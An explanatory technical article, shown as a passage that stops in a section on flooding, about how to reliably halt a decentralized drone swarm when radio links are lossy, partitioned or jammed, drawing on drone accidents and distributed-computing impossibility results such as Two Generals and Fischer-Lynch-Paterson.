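# Reliably halting a decentralized swarm when communications are degraded

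## What a halt order has to achieve

A swarm is a group of autonomous units (drones, ground robots or software agents) that coordinate mainly by communicating with nearby peers, without one controller directing each of them. To halt a swarm is to make every unit drop its task and enter the halted state, a condition the designers chose in advance as safe, such as landed, hovering or powered off. The operator is the person or station authorized to halt the swarm, and the halt order is the message that tells the units to halt. Halting a swarm is harder than halting one drone over a good radio link because there are many units, most of them may be out of the operator's radio range, and the links may be poor or under attack.

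Swarms large enough to raise the problem already exist. In a US military field trial in November 2021, one person commanded 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). In July 2026, India's defence research organisation was seeking a jam-proof cluster of 50 drones that would fly less than half a metre apart under a single operator (Rana, 2026, *Post-Sindoor, DRDO eyes jam-proof desi swarm with 50 drones, one operator*).

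In a hypothetical case, one hundred multirotor drones are surveying a flooded valley, with one ground station at the valley's mouth. Twenty are within the station's radio range. The other eighty receive its messages only through other drones, and the farthest is four hops away. The operator sees a rescue helicopter coming up the valley and presses the halt button.

### Four requirements

For the halt to succeed, four things have to happen:

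1. Delivery: the order reaches each of the 100 drones.
2. Authentication: each drone can tell that the order is genuine.
3. Compliance: each drone actually stops.
4. Confirmation: the operator learns that it has.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. Drone 57 may be able to obey the order but never receive it, because it is alone behind a ridge with no peer in range. All 100 drones may receive the order but be unable to check where it came from, so they must either obey anyone with a transmitter or ignore every halt order. A drone may accept the order but be unable to carry it out. Or all 100 may stop but only 97 replies come back, so the operator can't tell the helicopter pilot whether three drones are still flying.

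Several of these failures occurred within about a minute in an accident in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. A pilot launched 500 light-show drones over Victoria Harbour, in wind that rose to more than twice their limit. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, reconstructs the events from a recording of the control screen. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position but had not selected any aircraft, so the order went to none of them. Five seconds later, a second attempt reached every drone that still had a connection. Most switched to holding mode but still lost height, because their motors could not produce enough lift in that wind. The control computer then lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the water.

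These drones flew preset paths and were controlled by one computer over Wi-Fi, so they were not a decentralized swarm, and nobody was attacking them. The lesson about confirmation still applies. When contact broke, the screen still showed most of the drones in holding mode, but this indicated only the mode they had adopted, not whether they were holding still.

Confirmation can also fail when everything before it works. Marshall and Everson (2019), in *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System*, tested a radio cut-off for drones at the US Army Research Laboratory. In a bench test with indicator lights in place of the power relays, all eight units responded to the kill command within a fraction of a second. But when all eight replied at once, the ground radio might receive only four of the replies, and the operator's display lagged behind. This happened with eight replies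 on cheap radios with a direct link, whereas in the valley 100 replies have to pass through twenty drones.

The same device used only one-byte messages, and its command to disable all units was a single fixed value. A signature does not fit in one byte, so any protection against a forged order would have had to come from the underlying radio layer.

### Choosing the halted state

A halt order is only meaningful once someone has decided what a stopped unit does. A ground robot can usually stand where it is. A multirotor falls without power, and hovering drains its battery, so a hovering drone still needs a place to land. The Melbourne drones could hover for about 26 minutes at most, so one that had already flown for 16 would have had about ten left.

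Ordering a whole swarm home can also be dangerous. The Melbourne drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, and a return order to all of them would probably have caused multiple collisions, according to the ATSB. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a remedy in which each drone flies home in an altitude corridor assigned in advance by its identification number. Returning home is the preferred way to halt in this design, but a drone too badly damaged for a controlled return, for instance one that has lost navigation, makes an emergency landing instead.

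Landing on the spot is the usual fallback in research. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open platform for fast drone swarms, a safety program lands any drone that leaves a permitted zone or can no longer estimate its position accurately enough. This is sensible in a hall with a flat floor, but over floodwater it means losing the drone. In the valley, the operator may have to accept that loss, because 100 drones hovering in front of a helicopter are not safe. Cutting the power is harsher. Marshall and Everson call it a "hard kill", expect it to wreck the vehicle, and recommend developing a "soft kill" that still permits a controlled landing. They wanted the hard kill available because a drone that flies away out of control can be worse than a crash.

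Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice. At a 500-drone show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, drones collided after launch and one struck and seriously injured a child. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot let the show continue because he or she judged this safest for the audience, given the steps involved in pausing, the recovery of airborne drones and their planned flight paths. The remaining drones landed without further incident. This is the pilot's own account, and the outcome does not prove that pausing would have gone worse. But it is a bad sign for a halt procedure when a competent person has reason to avoid it in the emergency it exists for.

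In a mixed swarm, the same halt order has to produce different behaviour in different units. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed-wing aircraft that circle above quadcopters and carry their communications. The quadcopters can hover when told to halt, but the fixed-wing aircraft cannot. The landing sequence also matters, because the quadcopters may never receive the order to land if the aircraft carrying their messages lands first.

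### One transmitter or many relays

The simplest way to deliver a halt order is to broadcast it from one transmitter strong enough for every unit to receive. No peer then has to forward the order or be trustworthy. If all 100 drones were in range of the station, there would be a good case for relying on the broadcast alone.

Taranta and colleagues began with a similar design, ordinary Wi-Fi with every vehicle connected to central access points. It worked poorly in the concrete training towns where they ran their trials. Crews had to survey each site and install equipment before a mission, and large dead zones still remained. The team moved to a mesh network, in which any radio can relay messages from others. Messages could then reach a vehicle inside a building through another vehicle at the door, and the loss of a ground radio no longer cut off the swarm. A parallel team in the same military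 programme kept access points and found that two neighbouring vehicles could not exchange messages unless both had a working link to the access point, which raised the risk of collisions.

Central control remains the norm outside such projects. *Innovation From Above* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes drone groups as generally controlled centrally over mobile networks, and a decentralized mesh as less prone to interference and more flexible.

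Relaying messages can congest the network as a swarm grows. With the standard messaging software for their robots, Taranta and colleagues could not get the mesh to work beyond a few tens of vehicles, because retransmissions from so many radios on the same frequencies interfered with one another. They wrote replacement software that numbers each transmission for important messages, so that a receiver can detect a gap in the sequence and request what is missing. This suits a halt order well as long as some transmissions get through, but a drone that receives none cannot detect that it has missed the order.

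The same team used the mesh to coordinate the swarm but kept a separate radio channel for the emergency stop. On that channel, the operator could broadcast directly to all aircraft to make them land and disarm at once. In the valley, a channel with the same range as the station's ordinary radio would directly stop 20 of the 100 drones. The other 80 would depend on relays, and each relay would have to forward the order before landing or switching off.

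### What can go wrong

Four kinds of failure affect the links. The mildest is random loss, where each transmission over a link fails with some probability, called the loss rate. If the loss rate is 10% and losses are independent, the chance that all twenty drones in range receive a single transmission is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A few repeats are enough to largely fix this. If the station sends the order three times, each drone misses all three with probability 0.001, and the chance that all twenty receive it at least once rises to about 98%.

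Delay means the order arrives late, perhaps after the helicopter does. A partition splits the network into groups that cannot exchange messages, for example when the only drone linking the upper valley to the lower one runs out of battery. Repeating the order will not get it to the group that is cut off until some unit moves and restores the connection.

Jamming is when an adversary transmits so that others cannot receive. Unlike random losses, the losses from jamming come together, at a place and time the jammer chooses. Common swarm radios are easy targets because many use the crowded 2.4 GHz band, according to *Towards Secure Wireless Mesh Networks for UAV Swarm Connectivity* (2021). Designers are responding by making drones less dependent on the link, which also makes them harder to halt. Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a drone cut off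 from its operator should carry on with tasks loaded before launch. A swarm built that way would continue after losing contact, whereas a swarm that needs its permission renewed would stop once that permission expired.

The remaining two failures affect the units themselves. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* defines a crash as a unit working correctly and then stopping permanently. A drone whose flight computer has crashed in this sense may drop, or drift off with its motors running, and it will not respond to an order sent to that computer. Modern swarms also compensate for missing members. In simulations reported in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), drones without a coordinator re-formed a picture after half of them had silently vanished. This suggests that after a partial halt,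 the remaining drones may take over the halted drones' work unless they can distinguish halted peers from lost ones.

A compromised unit, meaning one under an adversary's control, may fail to forward the halt order, delay it, alter it or invent one. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault. Compromise can also spread. The simulated drones in *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) all carry the same dormant malware in their firmware, and an active copy disrupts the swarm while spreading to neighbouring drones. A real swarm could be exposed in the same way if its drones shared a software supplier.

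### How much can be assumed about time

Whether an operator can set a deadline depends on what is known about delays. The standard terms for this come from *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988).

A synchronous system has a known upper limit, Δ, on how long a message takes, and another on how much faster one processor can run than another. If Δ is half a second per hop in the valley, including retries, the order reaches the farthest drone within two seconds and its reply is back within four. If no reply has arrived by then, there is a fault. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so however long a drone has been silent, it may have crashed or may only be very slow. Chandra and Toueg identify the difficulty of telling these apart as the root of the impossibility results for such systems.

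Partly synchronous systems lie between the two. In one version, a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows its value. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward, and messages may be late or lost before then. This second version resembles a swarm under jamming, where little gets through until the jammer moves away or runs out of power and the links recover. Dwork and colleagues need the good period to last only long enough for the protocol to finish. But they still have to assume that such a period comes, and a well-placed jammer with mains power could prevent it indefinitely.

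Dwork and colleagues reject guessing a time limit and treating any slower unit as faulty, because if the limit is too short, every working unit will soon be treated as faulty. In the valley, the station would treat drones that were merely slow as faulty. Drones that stop after too short a silence from the station would produce a false halt, a stop that no authorized operator wanted.

### Four different promises

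"The swarm will halt" can be a promise of four quite different things.

The weakest guarantee is that every unit eventually halts. Textbook reliable broadcast has this form. Bieniusa's *Fault-tolerance in Message-Passing Distributed Systems* defines it to mean that if one correct unit delivers a message, every correct unit does, even when the sender crashes partway through. If the station loses power after reaching eleven drones, a plain one-shot send may leave the rest without the halt order. With reliable broadcast, those eleven pass the order on until all the others have it. But the guarantee sets no deadline, and a drone that stops because its battery is empty also satisfies it. It also covers only correct units, which excludes crashed and compromised ones, so it may not cover the drone an operator most wants to stop.

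The next promise is that every unit halts within a known time. This requires a known delay per hop, a known maximum number of hops and no network partition. With the figures above, the last drone receives the order after two seconds. At 10 metres per second, it has flown 20 metres by then and has not begun to brake. If the links are only partly synchronous, the time limit starts when they recover, not when the operator sends the order.

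Halting at the same moment is a stricter requirement, and it matters in close formations. At 5 metres per second a drone covers half a metre in a tenth of a second, so in a swarm as tight as the one India is seeking, a drone that brakes a tenth of a second after the one ahead has used up the whole gap. The operator can name a future time in the order, say 14:05:00, and each drone stops when its own clock reaches that time. This works if the clocks agree and every drone has the order by 14:05. A drone that missed the order flies into neighbours that have already stopped, and those neighbours had no sure way to detect that it had missed the order, a limit that the impossibility proofs make precise.

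The last promise is that each unit halts with a stated probability, usually by a deadline. Marshall and Everson found it "highly likely" that a radio would receive a signal at least once in 15 transmissions, which took a little over two seconds. The chance that every unit halts falls as the swarm grows. If each of 100 drones halts with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them halt is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance that all of them halt, each drone needs a probability of about 0.9999. Jamming makes both the repetition estimate and the swarm estimate unreliable, because a jammer on one hillside can block the signal to thirty drones at once and through every repetition, however low the loss rate was in testing.

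## What no protocol can guarantee

Drone 57 is alone behind a ridge, and no messages reach it. The operator may have sent nothing, or may have sent a halt order a minute ago that the ridge or a jammer blocked. The drone can act only on its programming, its clock, its sensor readings and the messages it has already received. These are the same in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both.

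A drone that keeps flying when it receives no signal will also keep flying when the operator has ordered a halt that never arrived. Better encoding, more repeats and more relays can't change that while the drone remains cut off, because they all work by getting a message to it. If the drone instead stops when it receives no signal, anyone who can jam its radio can stop it, and it will also stop when a ridge blocks the signal.

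Randomizing the decision to stop doesn't help. Suppose the drone stops with probability p after a minute of silence. A unit in the same local state in two situations makes a given decision with the same probability in both. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) uses this standard lemma in its proofs. The drone therefore misses a blocked halt order with probability 1 − p and stops falsely with probability p when no order was sent. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever the value of p. If p is 0.3, the drone misses 70% of blocked orders and stops falsely in 30% of the silences when no order was sent.

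If a drone halts when it stops receiving regular "continue" messages from the station, the operator can halt it by no longer sending them, and a jammer can halt it by blocking them. The drone cannot tell which has happened. Using a lease, which is permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it, means accepting false halts from jamming in order to stop units that no order can reach.

The argument applies only to a unit that is completely cut off. If drone 57 can see its neighbours landing or a flare from the operator, it has another channel, and a designer can program it to treat either sight as an order to halt.

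### Two drones that must stop together

Even a unit that receives messages may be unable to coordinate its stop with another unit. The classic proof uses the Two Generals problem, or coordinated attack problem. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published an early form in *Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications* (1975), and Jim Gray formalized it in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978).

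*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells the story of two army divisions camped on hilltops above an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Although every trip goes smoothly on the night of the story, the generals can never safely decide to attack.

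The same problem arises for two drones, A and B, flying in line half a metre apart. Drone A has received a halt order from the station and must pass it to B. If only one of them brakes, they may collide, so they must either brake together or both fly on. Drone A sends "brake at 14:05:00". It can safely brake only if B has received this message, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B can safely brake only if the acknowledgement arrived, since otherwise A will fly on. So A acknowledges the acknowledgement, but then A has no confirmation that its last message arrived.

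This story shows only that one obvious protocol fails. The proof covers every protocol with fixed rules, provided that any message may be lost and that B flies on if it receives nothing:

1. Suppose some protocol guarantees that the drones brake together or not at all, and that in at least one possible course of events they do brake.
2. Among all the courses of events in which they brake, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived, because B would otherwise have flown on.
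3. Look at the last message to arrive before they braked. Say it went from A to B.
4. Now change the story so that this message never arrives, and neither does any message after it.
5. Drone A has received exactly the same messages as before, so it brakes at 14:05:00 as before.
6. The protocol guarantees that A never brakes alone, so B brakes too.
7. The drones have now braked with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

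If the last message went from B to A, the same argument works with the names swapped. So any protocol that never lets one drone brake alone also never lets either drone brake. Adding more acknowledgements can't fix this, because the proof removes them one at a time.

However, the pattern of losses matters. If everything A sends is certain to reach B, and only B's replies can fail, A can solve the problem by naming a time for both to brake. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) works out which patterns of loss make the problem unsolvable, for a large class of cases in which the two messages of a round never both fail. For a halt order, this is an argument for putting the money into a strong link from the station to the drones. A weak return link can leave the operator without confirmation, but it doesn't prevent the drones from stopping.

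Coordinated stopping cannot be guaranteed even if the drones are allowed to brake at different times. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message may fail, no useful protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Over links that can fail without limit, a swarm can therefore meet the reasonable-sounding safety requirement "all units stop or none does" only by never stopping. A designer has to drop the "or none does" and let each drone that receives the order stop, whatever the others do.

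One genuine reply from drone B is enough for the operator to know that B received the order. B doesn't need to know whether its reply arrived. An endless chain of acknowledgements begins only when both sides must be certain before either acts.

### Common knowledge and its substitutes

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what each unit knows. In their main definition, a unit knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with what the unit has observed. Every unit may know that a halt is planned without knowing that the others know it too. A fact is common knowledge when every unit knows it, every unit knows that every unit knows it, and so on without end.

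"Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment" (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that two generals can attack together only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Drones that must stop together need the same common knowledge of the stop. Each message adds at most one level. When drone A's order arrives, B knows of the planned stop. When B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows. Even a thousand delivered messages add at most a thousand levels, so the drones still don't have common knowledge of the stop.

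Under their theorem for unreliable links, if messages may fail arbitrarily, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not also have become common knowledge if no messages had arrived. With a shared clock, the time is common knowledge even without messages. The whole swarm can therefore stop together at 17:00 if every drone had that stop time in its program before launch, but an order sent at 16:20 can't guarantee that the drones will stop together at 16:30.

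Reliable delivery alone doesn't give the station and a drone common knowledge of an order. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after exactly 0.1 seconds, and the station sends an order that doesn't mention the time. After 0.1 seconds, the station knows that the drone has the order. But the drone can't tell whether the order arrived immediately or late, so it has to wait 0.1 seconds after receiving it to be sure that the station knows. The station can't be sure that the drone has finished waiting until 0.2 seconds after sending the order. Each further level of "the station knows that the drone knows" takes another 0.1 seconds, so ten levels take a second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the station and the drone never reach it.

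If the swarm shares a perfect clock, and a halt order includes its sending time and is certain to arrive within 0.1 seconds, the order becomes common knowledge 0.1 seconds after it is sent. But real clocks and radios always have some uncertainty, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can never attain common knowledge of anything new. The same is true of people. In one of their puzzles, a father makes an announcement to his children, but he can't be certain that they all take it in at the same instant.

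Yet distributed databases coordinate their work every day. Halpern and Moses explain that few tasks need perfect simultaneity, and they define three weaker states of knowledge, each of which corresponds to a kind of halt.

| State of knowledge | What the swarm can do | What the links and clocks must provide |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | All units stop within ε seconds of one another | Every broadcast reaches all units, with arrival times at most ε seconds apart |
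| Timestamped common knowledge | Each unit stops when its own clock reads an agreed time | Every message arrives within a known time, and the clocks differ by no more than a known amount |
| Eventual common knowledge | All units stop sooner or later | Every message arrives in the end, however late |

For a close formation, the timestamped version is good enough. If the clocks agree to within a thousandth of a second, drones flying half a metre apart at 5 metres per second start braking within half a centimetre of the ideal point. The ε version is more dangerous there because the units can behave inconsistently between the first unit's action and the last, and drones in formation can collide during that interval. Halpern and Moses compare it to the "window of vulnerability" in a database, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others haven't, though a database can usually recover.

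The swarm can't attain any of the three over links on which any message may fail. If delays have no limit but every message eventually arrives, it can attain the eventual version, but not the ε version for any fixed ε. In that case, an operator can promise that every drone will eventually stop, but not that they will all stop within ten seconds of one another.

Later work has looked for more useful compromises. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a notion of common knowledge that still works in some changing situations where the traditional kind never arises. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) considers units that must act in a fixed order while communicating over links whose random delays follow a known distribution. Its protocol uses that distribution to do significantly better than one that assumes nothing about delays. A mixed swarm faces this kind of task when its quadcopters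 must land before the aircraft that relay their messages.

### Trading certainty for odds

The Two Generals proof assumes that the units follow fixed rules. If they can make random choices and a small chance of disagreement is acceptable, the problem has a solution. *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols* (Varghese and Lynch, 1992) presents such a protocol and a limit on how well any such protocol can perform.

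Their protocol works as follows for drones A and B with ten rounds of messages. Before the first round, A picks a secret number from 1 to 10 at random and includes it in its messages. Each drone also keeps a level, which starts at 0. When a drone hears that the other is at level k, it moves up to level k + 1. After the tenth round, a drone stops if it knows of the halt order, knows the secret number, and has a level at least as high as that number.

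If every message arrives, both drones reach level 10 and both stop. Suppose instead that a jammer lets five full rounds through, then lets only A's message through in round six, and blocks everything after that. Drone B ends at level 6 and A at level 5. Both stop if the secret number is 5 or less, and neither stops if it is 7 or more. If it is 6, which has a probability of 10%, only B stops. The jammer can't make disagreement more likely than this, because the two levels never differ by more than one, so at most one secret number can make the drones disagree.

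This depends on the jammer not knowing the secret number. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) assume that the adversary can see where messages are going but can't read their contents. A jammer that could read the number would know when to cut the link and could cause a disagreement every time. The notes also extend the protocol to networks where messages need several hops, as long as there are enough rounds for a message to cross the network.

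Varghese and Lynch proved that L/U can't exceed N, where L is the probability that all the units act when conditions are good, U is the worst-case probability that some act and others don't, and N is the number of rounds. Suppose an operator has 20 rounds and can tolerate a 1% risk that only some of the drones stop. Then the probability that they all stop is at most 20%, even if every message arrives. If the order has to work every time in good conditions and the risk can't exceed 0.1%, the drones need at least 1,000 rounds, which take over eight minutes at half a second each.

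The probability of stopping has to rise from 0, when no messages arrive, to 1, when they all do. A chain of loss patterns connects these two cases, and at each step along it, one of the two drones can't tell the two neighboring patterns apart. That drone's probability of stopping can't change at that step, and the other drone's probability can't differ from it by more than the permitted risk of disagreement. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that with R rounds, this risk must be at least 1/R. The older lower bound was 1/(R + 1). The protocol achieves exactly 1/R, so that is the lowest possible risk.

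The protocol would be a poor bargain for an emergency stop in any case.

In the jamming example, both drones keep flying in 40% of cases even though eleven messages got through. The protocol keeps disagreement rare by often stopping neither drone, but an operator clearing the air for a helicopter would usually prefer a partial stop to none.

Random losses are far easier to overcome than losses chosen by a jammer. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir and colleagues, 2026) studies units whose broadcasts each reach either all the other units or none, and fail independently with probability q. Certain agreement is still impossible, but the paper's protocol for n units uses at most rn broadcasts in 2r rounds and has an error probability of q to the power of rn. For ten units that lose half of all broadcasts, four rounds bring the error probability down to about one in a million.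 Against a jammer, no four-round protocol that always works in good conditions can get it below one in four. The all-or-none assumption is generous, though, since in a real valley one drone may receive a broadcast that its neighbour misses.

### One crash and no clocks

The best-known impossibility result in the field concerns consensus, in which the units start with possibly different values and all working units have to settle on one of them. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee this under the following assumptions:

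- Delays have no upper limit, and neither does the difference in speed between units.
- The units have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and they have no way of detecting that another unit has crashed.
- Each unit follows fixed rules without tossing coins.
- At most one unit may crash, at any moment and without warning.
- The message system is otherwise perfect. It delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order.

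The theorem applies even to protocols with weak requirements. The units choose between 0 and 1, both outcomes must be possible, no two units may decide differently, and at least one unit must eventually decide. For every protocol that never produces contradictory decisions, there is still some sequence of events in which no unit ever decides.

The proof follows the state of the whole system, which consists of every unit's state and every message in transit. The system is open if it could still end in either decision.

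First, some starting state is open. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. Some sets of starting values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Since any set can be turned into any other by changing one unit's value at a time, there would be two sets that differ in only one unit's value but lead to different outcomes. If that unit crashed before doing anything, the others could not tell the two starting states apart and would have to reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

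Next, Fischer and colleagues show that an open system can always stay open. For any message due for delivery, some ordering of events delivers it and still leaves both outcomes possible. If there were no such ordering, the outcome would at some point depend on which of two events happened first. If the events concern different units, their order makes no difference to the resulting state. If they concern the same unit, that unit might have crashed, and the others would have to decide without knowing which came first. In both cases the outcome can't depend on the order, which is a contradiction.

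Repeating this step forever, and always delivering the oldest waiting message to each unit in turn, gives an endless run without a decision. No unit crashes in that run, and every message arrives. The units still fail to decide because any of them might crash, so the others can't safely wait for one that has gone quiet or go ahead without it.

A second theorem in the paper shows that the obstacle is narrow, since consensus is possible even without clocks or limits on delay if more than half of the units are working at the start and none crashes during the protocol. With 100 drones, each one waits to hear from 50 others. The drones then exchange lists of whom they heard from until they can all identify the same core group, whose values determine the decision. A vote before takeoff can therefore tolerate 49 dead drones if the others keep working until it ends, but a vote in flight can stall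 because one drone might crash during it.

Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1, rather than concluding that consensus is hopeless in practice. The theorem proves only that no protocol can rule out a run that never reaches a decision, and it gives no estimate of how likely such a run is.

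### When delays settle down

Dwork and colleagues introduced more realistic timing assumptions, known as partial synchrony. Their protocols never let working units decide differently, however late messages arrive, and reach a decision once the limits on message delay and processor speed hold for long enough.

In outline, the units take turns as leader. A leader finds out which values the others can still accept, proposes one of them, and announces a decision only when enough units have committed to it. For crash faults, the protocol needs more than half of the units working. Any two majorities share at least one unit, and that unit's commitment prevents a later leader from getting a different value decided. If messages are late, a leader's turn may end without a decision, but another turn follows. When the links recover, some working leader completes its turn and the swarm decides.

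Without a majority requirement, two disconnected groups could make conflicting decisions. Suppose 50 of 100 drones could decide on their own, assuming the other 50 had crashed. If a partition split the swarm in half, each half would hear nothing from the other. One half could decide to halt and the other to continue, and neither would learn of the conflict until the links came back.

The paper won the Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize, and the citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with helping to show that systems can maintain safety at all times and make progress in stable periods. The term "safety" could mislead an operator, because here it means only that no two units make contradictory decisions. A hundred drones are safe in this sense even if they never agree on whether to land and keep flying towards the helicopter.

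### When messages vanish in every round

*Time Is Not a Healer* (Santoro and Widmayer, 1989) covers the opposite case, in which units work in perfectly synchronized rounds and never crash, but messages can be lost. If each of n units can send to every other, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when n − 1 messages may be lost in each round.

For 100 drones, that is 99 of the 9,900 messages they can send one another in a round, or 1%. So few losses are enough because one drone sends exactly 99 messages per round. The losses can therefore silence a whole drone, and a different one in the next round. A silenced drone plays the same role as the possibly crashed unit in the argument by Fischer and colleagues, so the swarm can remain undecided forever even though every drone's clock is right.

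With one fewer loss per round, the swarm can guarantee that a halt order reaches every drone. Suppose k of the 100 drones have the order and each repeats it to all the others in every round. They send k × (100 − k) messages to drones that don't have it, which is at least 99 as long as any drone lacks the order. If at most 98 messages can be lost per round, at least one new drone receives the order each round, so all 100 have it after at most 99 rounds. Because the drones know this limit in advance, they can all stop together at the end of the 99th round. At half a second per round, that takes about 50 seconds.

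When 99 messages can be lost each round, whether an order gets through depends on which ones are lost. If the losses always hit messages to drone 57, it receives nothing and the isolated-unit argument applies. If they silence a different drone each round, an order still spreads easily, because a drone holding it has to get through only once. A vote can fail in both situations. Drones in the valley have few neighbours, so even fewer losses can isolate one. A drone with three neighbours is cut off if its three incoming messages fail every round, which would barely raise the swarm's average loss rate.

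### An order needs delivery, a vote needs consensus

A halt order from one authorized operator doesn't require consensus, because the operator has already made the decision and the drones only have to receive it. The 1985 theorem that agreement can't be guaranteed if even one unit may crash therefore doesn't rule out a reliable off switch for a decentralized swarm.

The theorem assumes that message delays have no upper limit and that one drone may crash, but that every message eventually arrives. Under these assumptions, if the station sends the halt order to all 100 drones and each drone stops when it receives the order, every working drone eventually stops. The sequence of deliveries affects when each drone stops but can't keep any of them flying forever. Reliable broadcast doesn't require consensus either, so the halt order can still reach every working drone if the station fails partway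 through sending it.

In consensus, every working unit must eventually make a final decision for 0 or for 1. A drone waiting for an operator's order to stop, by contrast, never has to decide that no order is coming, because it can keep flying and still stop later. The endless run in the proof depends on forcing a choice between two final answers, and here only stopping is final.

Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee the operator a deadline for the halt, because message delays are unlimited. The main limit on a simple halt order, though, is that a drone can't obey a message it never receives.

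All this holds only if each drone may stop without waiting for the others. If the designer adds a rule such as "stop only when your neighbours are certain to stop", the Two Generals result applies in full. Such a rule makes sense in a formation with half-metre gaps, where a drone that stops first could be hit by the one behind it, but it is better to space the drones widely enough that they don't need the rule. In the valley, the order takes up to two seconds to reach the farthest drone, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. Drones that keep more than 10 metres apart in the direction of flight, plus a margin for differences in braking, can each stop as soon as they receive the order.

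Two operators can each have the authority to halt the swarm without the drones needing consensus, because the drones can obey whichever halt order arrives, and receiving both does no harm. But if one operator orders a halt while the other orders the swarm to continue, the drones have to agree on which order came first. A rule that a halt always overrides an order to continue removes that need, at least until someone wants to restart the swarm.

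A halt that the swarm decides on for itself is different because it requires consensus. Suppose the drones are to land if most of them detect the helicopter. Their observations differ and either answer is possible, but every drone must commit to the same one. The limits found by Fischer and colleagues and by Santoro and Widmayer therefore apply. Under partial synchrony, the drones can decide once the links recover, provided that more than half of them can communicate. If a partition leaves 60 drones in the lower valley and 40 in the upper, the 60 can vote to land, but the 40 can't reach any decision until the groups reconnect.

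An operator's halt order should therefore not have to pass through the swarm's voting system, even if the swarm votes on everything else. If one of the 40 drones in the upper valley already holds a valid order, it can land at once, but a majority rule would require it to keep flying. A designer may still want several units to approve a halt, to protect against a forged order from a compromised unit, but a jammer who separates those units can then block a genuine order.

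## Spreading the order from unit to unit

Drones need to receive a halt order, but they don't need to agree on it with each other. The simplest approach is therefore for the station to broadcast the order repeatedly, without waiting for replies, until every drone has very probably heard it.

### Repeating the broadcast

Suppose that all 100 drones are in range of the station and that the loss rate is 75%. A drone misses 15 independent broadcasts in a row with probability 0.75^15, or about 1.3%. The chance that at least one of the 100 drones misses all 15 is about 74%. With 33 broadcasts, that chance falls to about 0.75%.

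A much larger swarm needs only a few more broadcasts. For n drones, a loss rate of p and k broadcasts, the chance that at least one drone misses every broadcast is roughly n × p^k when that product is small. Each further broadcast multiplies this chance by p. At a 75% loss rate, getting it below 1% takes 33 broadcasts for a swarm of 100 and 41 for a swarm of 1,000. Marshall and Everson's radios sent 15 signals in a little over two seconds, and at that rate 33 broadcasts would take just under five seconds.

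This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real links tend to fail in stretches. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) found that long runs of lost packets were rarer than short ones but more common than independent losses would produce. During the drone flight in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), the data rate varied between almost nothing and about 35 megabits per second, largely depending on whether the mesh link between aircraft was available.

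Suppose that the link to drone 57 repeatedly goes dead for a minute and then works perfectly for 20 seconds. Its average loss rate is still 75%, but the drone now has about a 69% chance of missing a five-second burst of 33 broadcasts, instead of less than 0.01%, because the whole burst can fall within a dead minute. If the station sends the same 33 broadcasts two seconds apart, some of them will get through, but the halt may then take a minute. A jammer can create dead periods like these on purpose.

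Losses can also hit several drones at once. Kim, Wang and He, in *cETX*, observed that losses on neighbouring wireless links are correlated in both time and space, and warned of errors in popular measures of link quality that assume independence. Suppose again that each drone has a 1.3% chance of missing all 15 broadcasts, but that the drones always lose the same ones, perhaps because the station's antenna is faulty. The chance that at least one drone misses the order is then only 1.3%, instead of 74% with independent losses, but if one misses it, all 100 do. The average loss rate is the same in both cases, so a designer also has to measure how strongly losses are correlated across links. Srinivasan, Jain and colleagues propose a metric for this in *The κ Factor*.

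### Flooding

In the valley, only 20 drones can hear the station, so the others depend on relays. The most direct way to use them is flooding:

1. The station gives the order a number and broadcasts it.
2. A drone that hears this number for the first time stores the order, waits for a short random time and broadcasts it.
3. A drone that hears the same number again ignores it.

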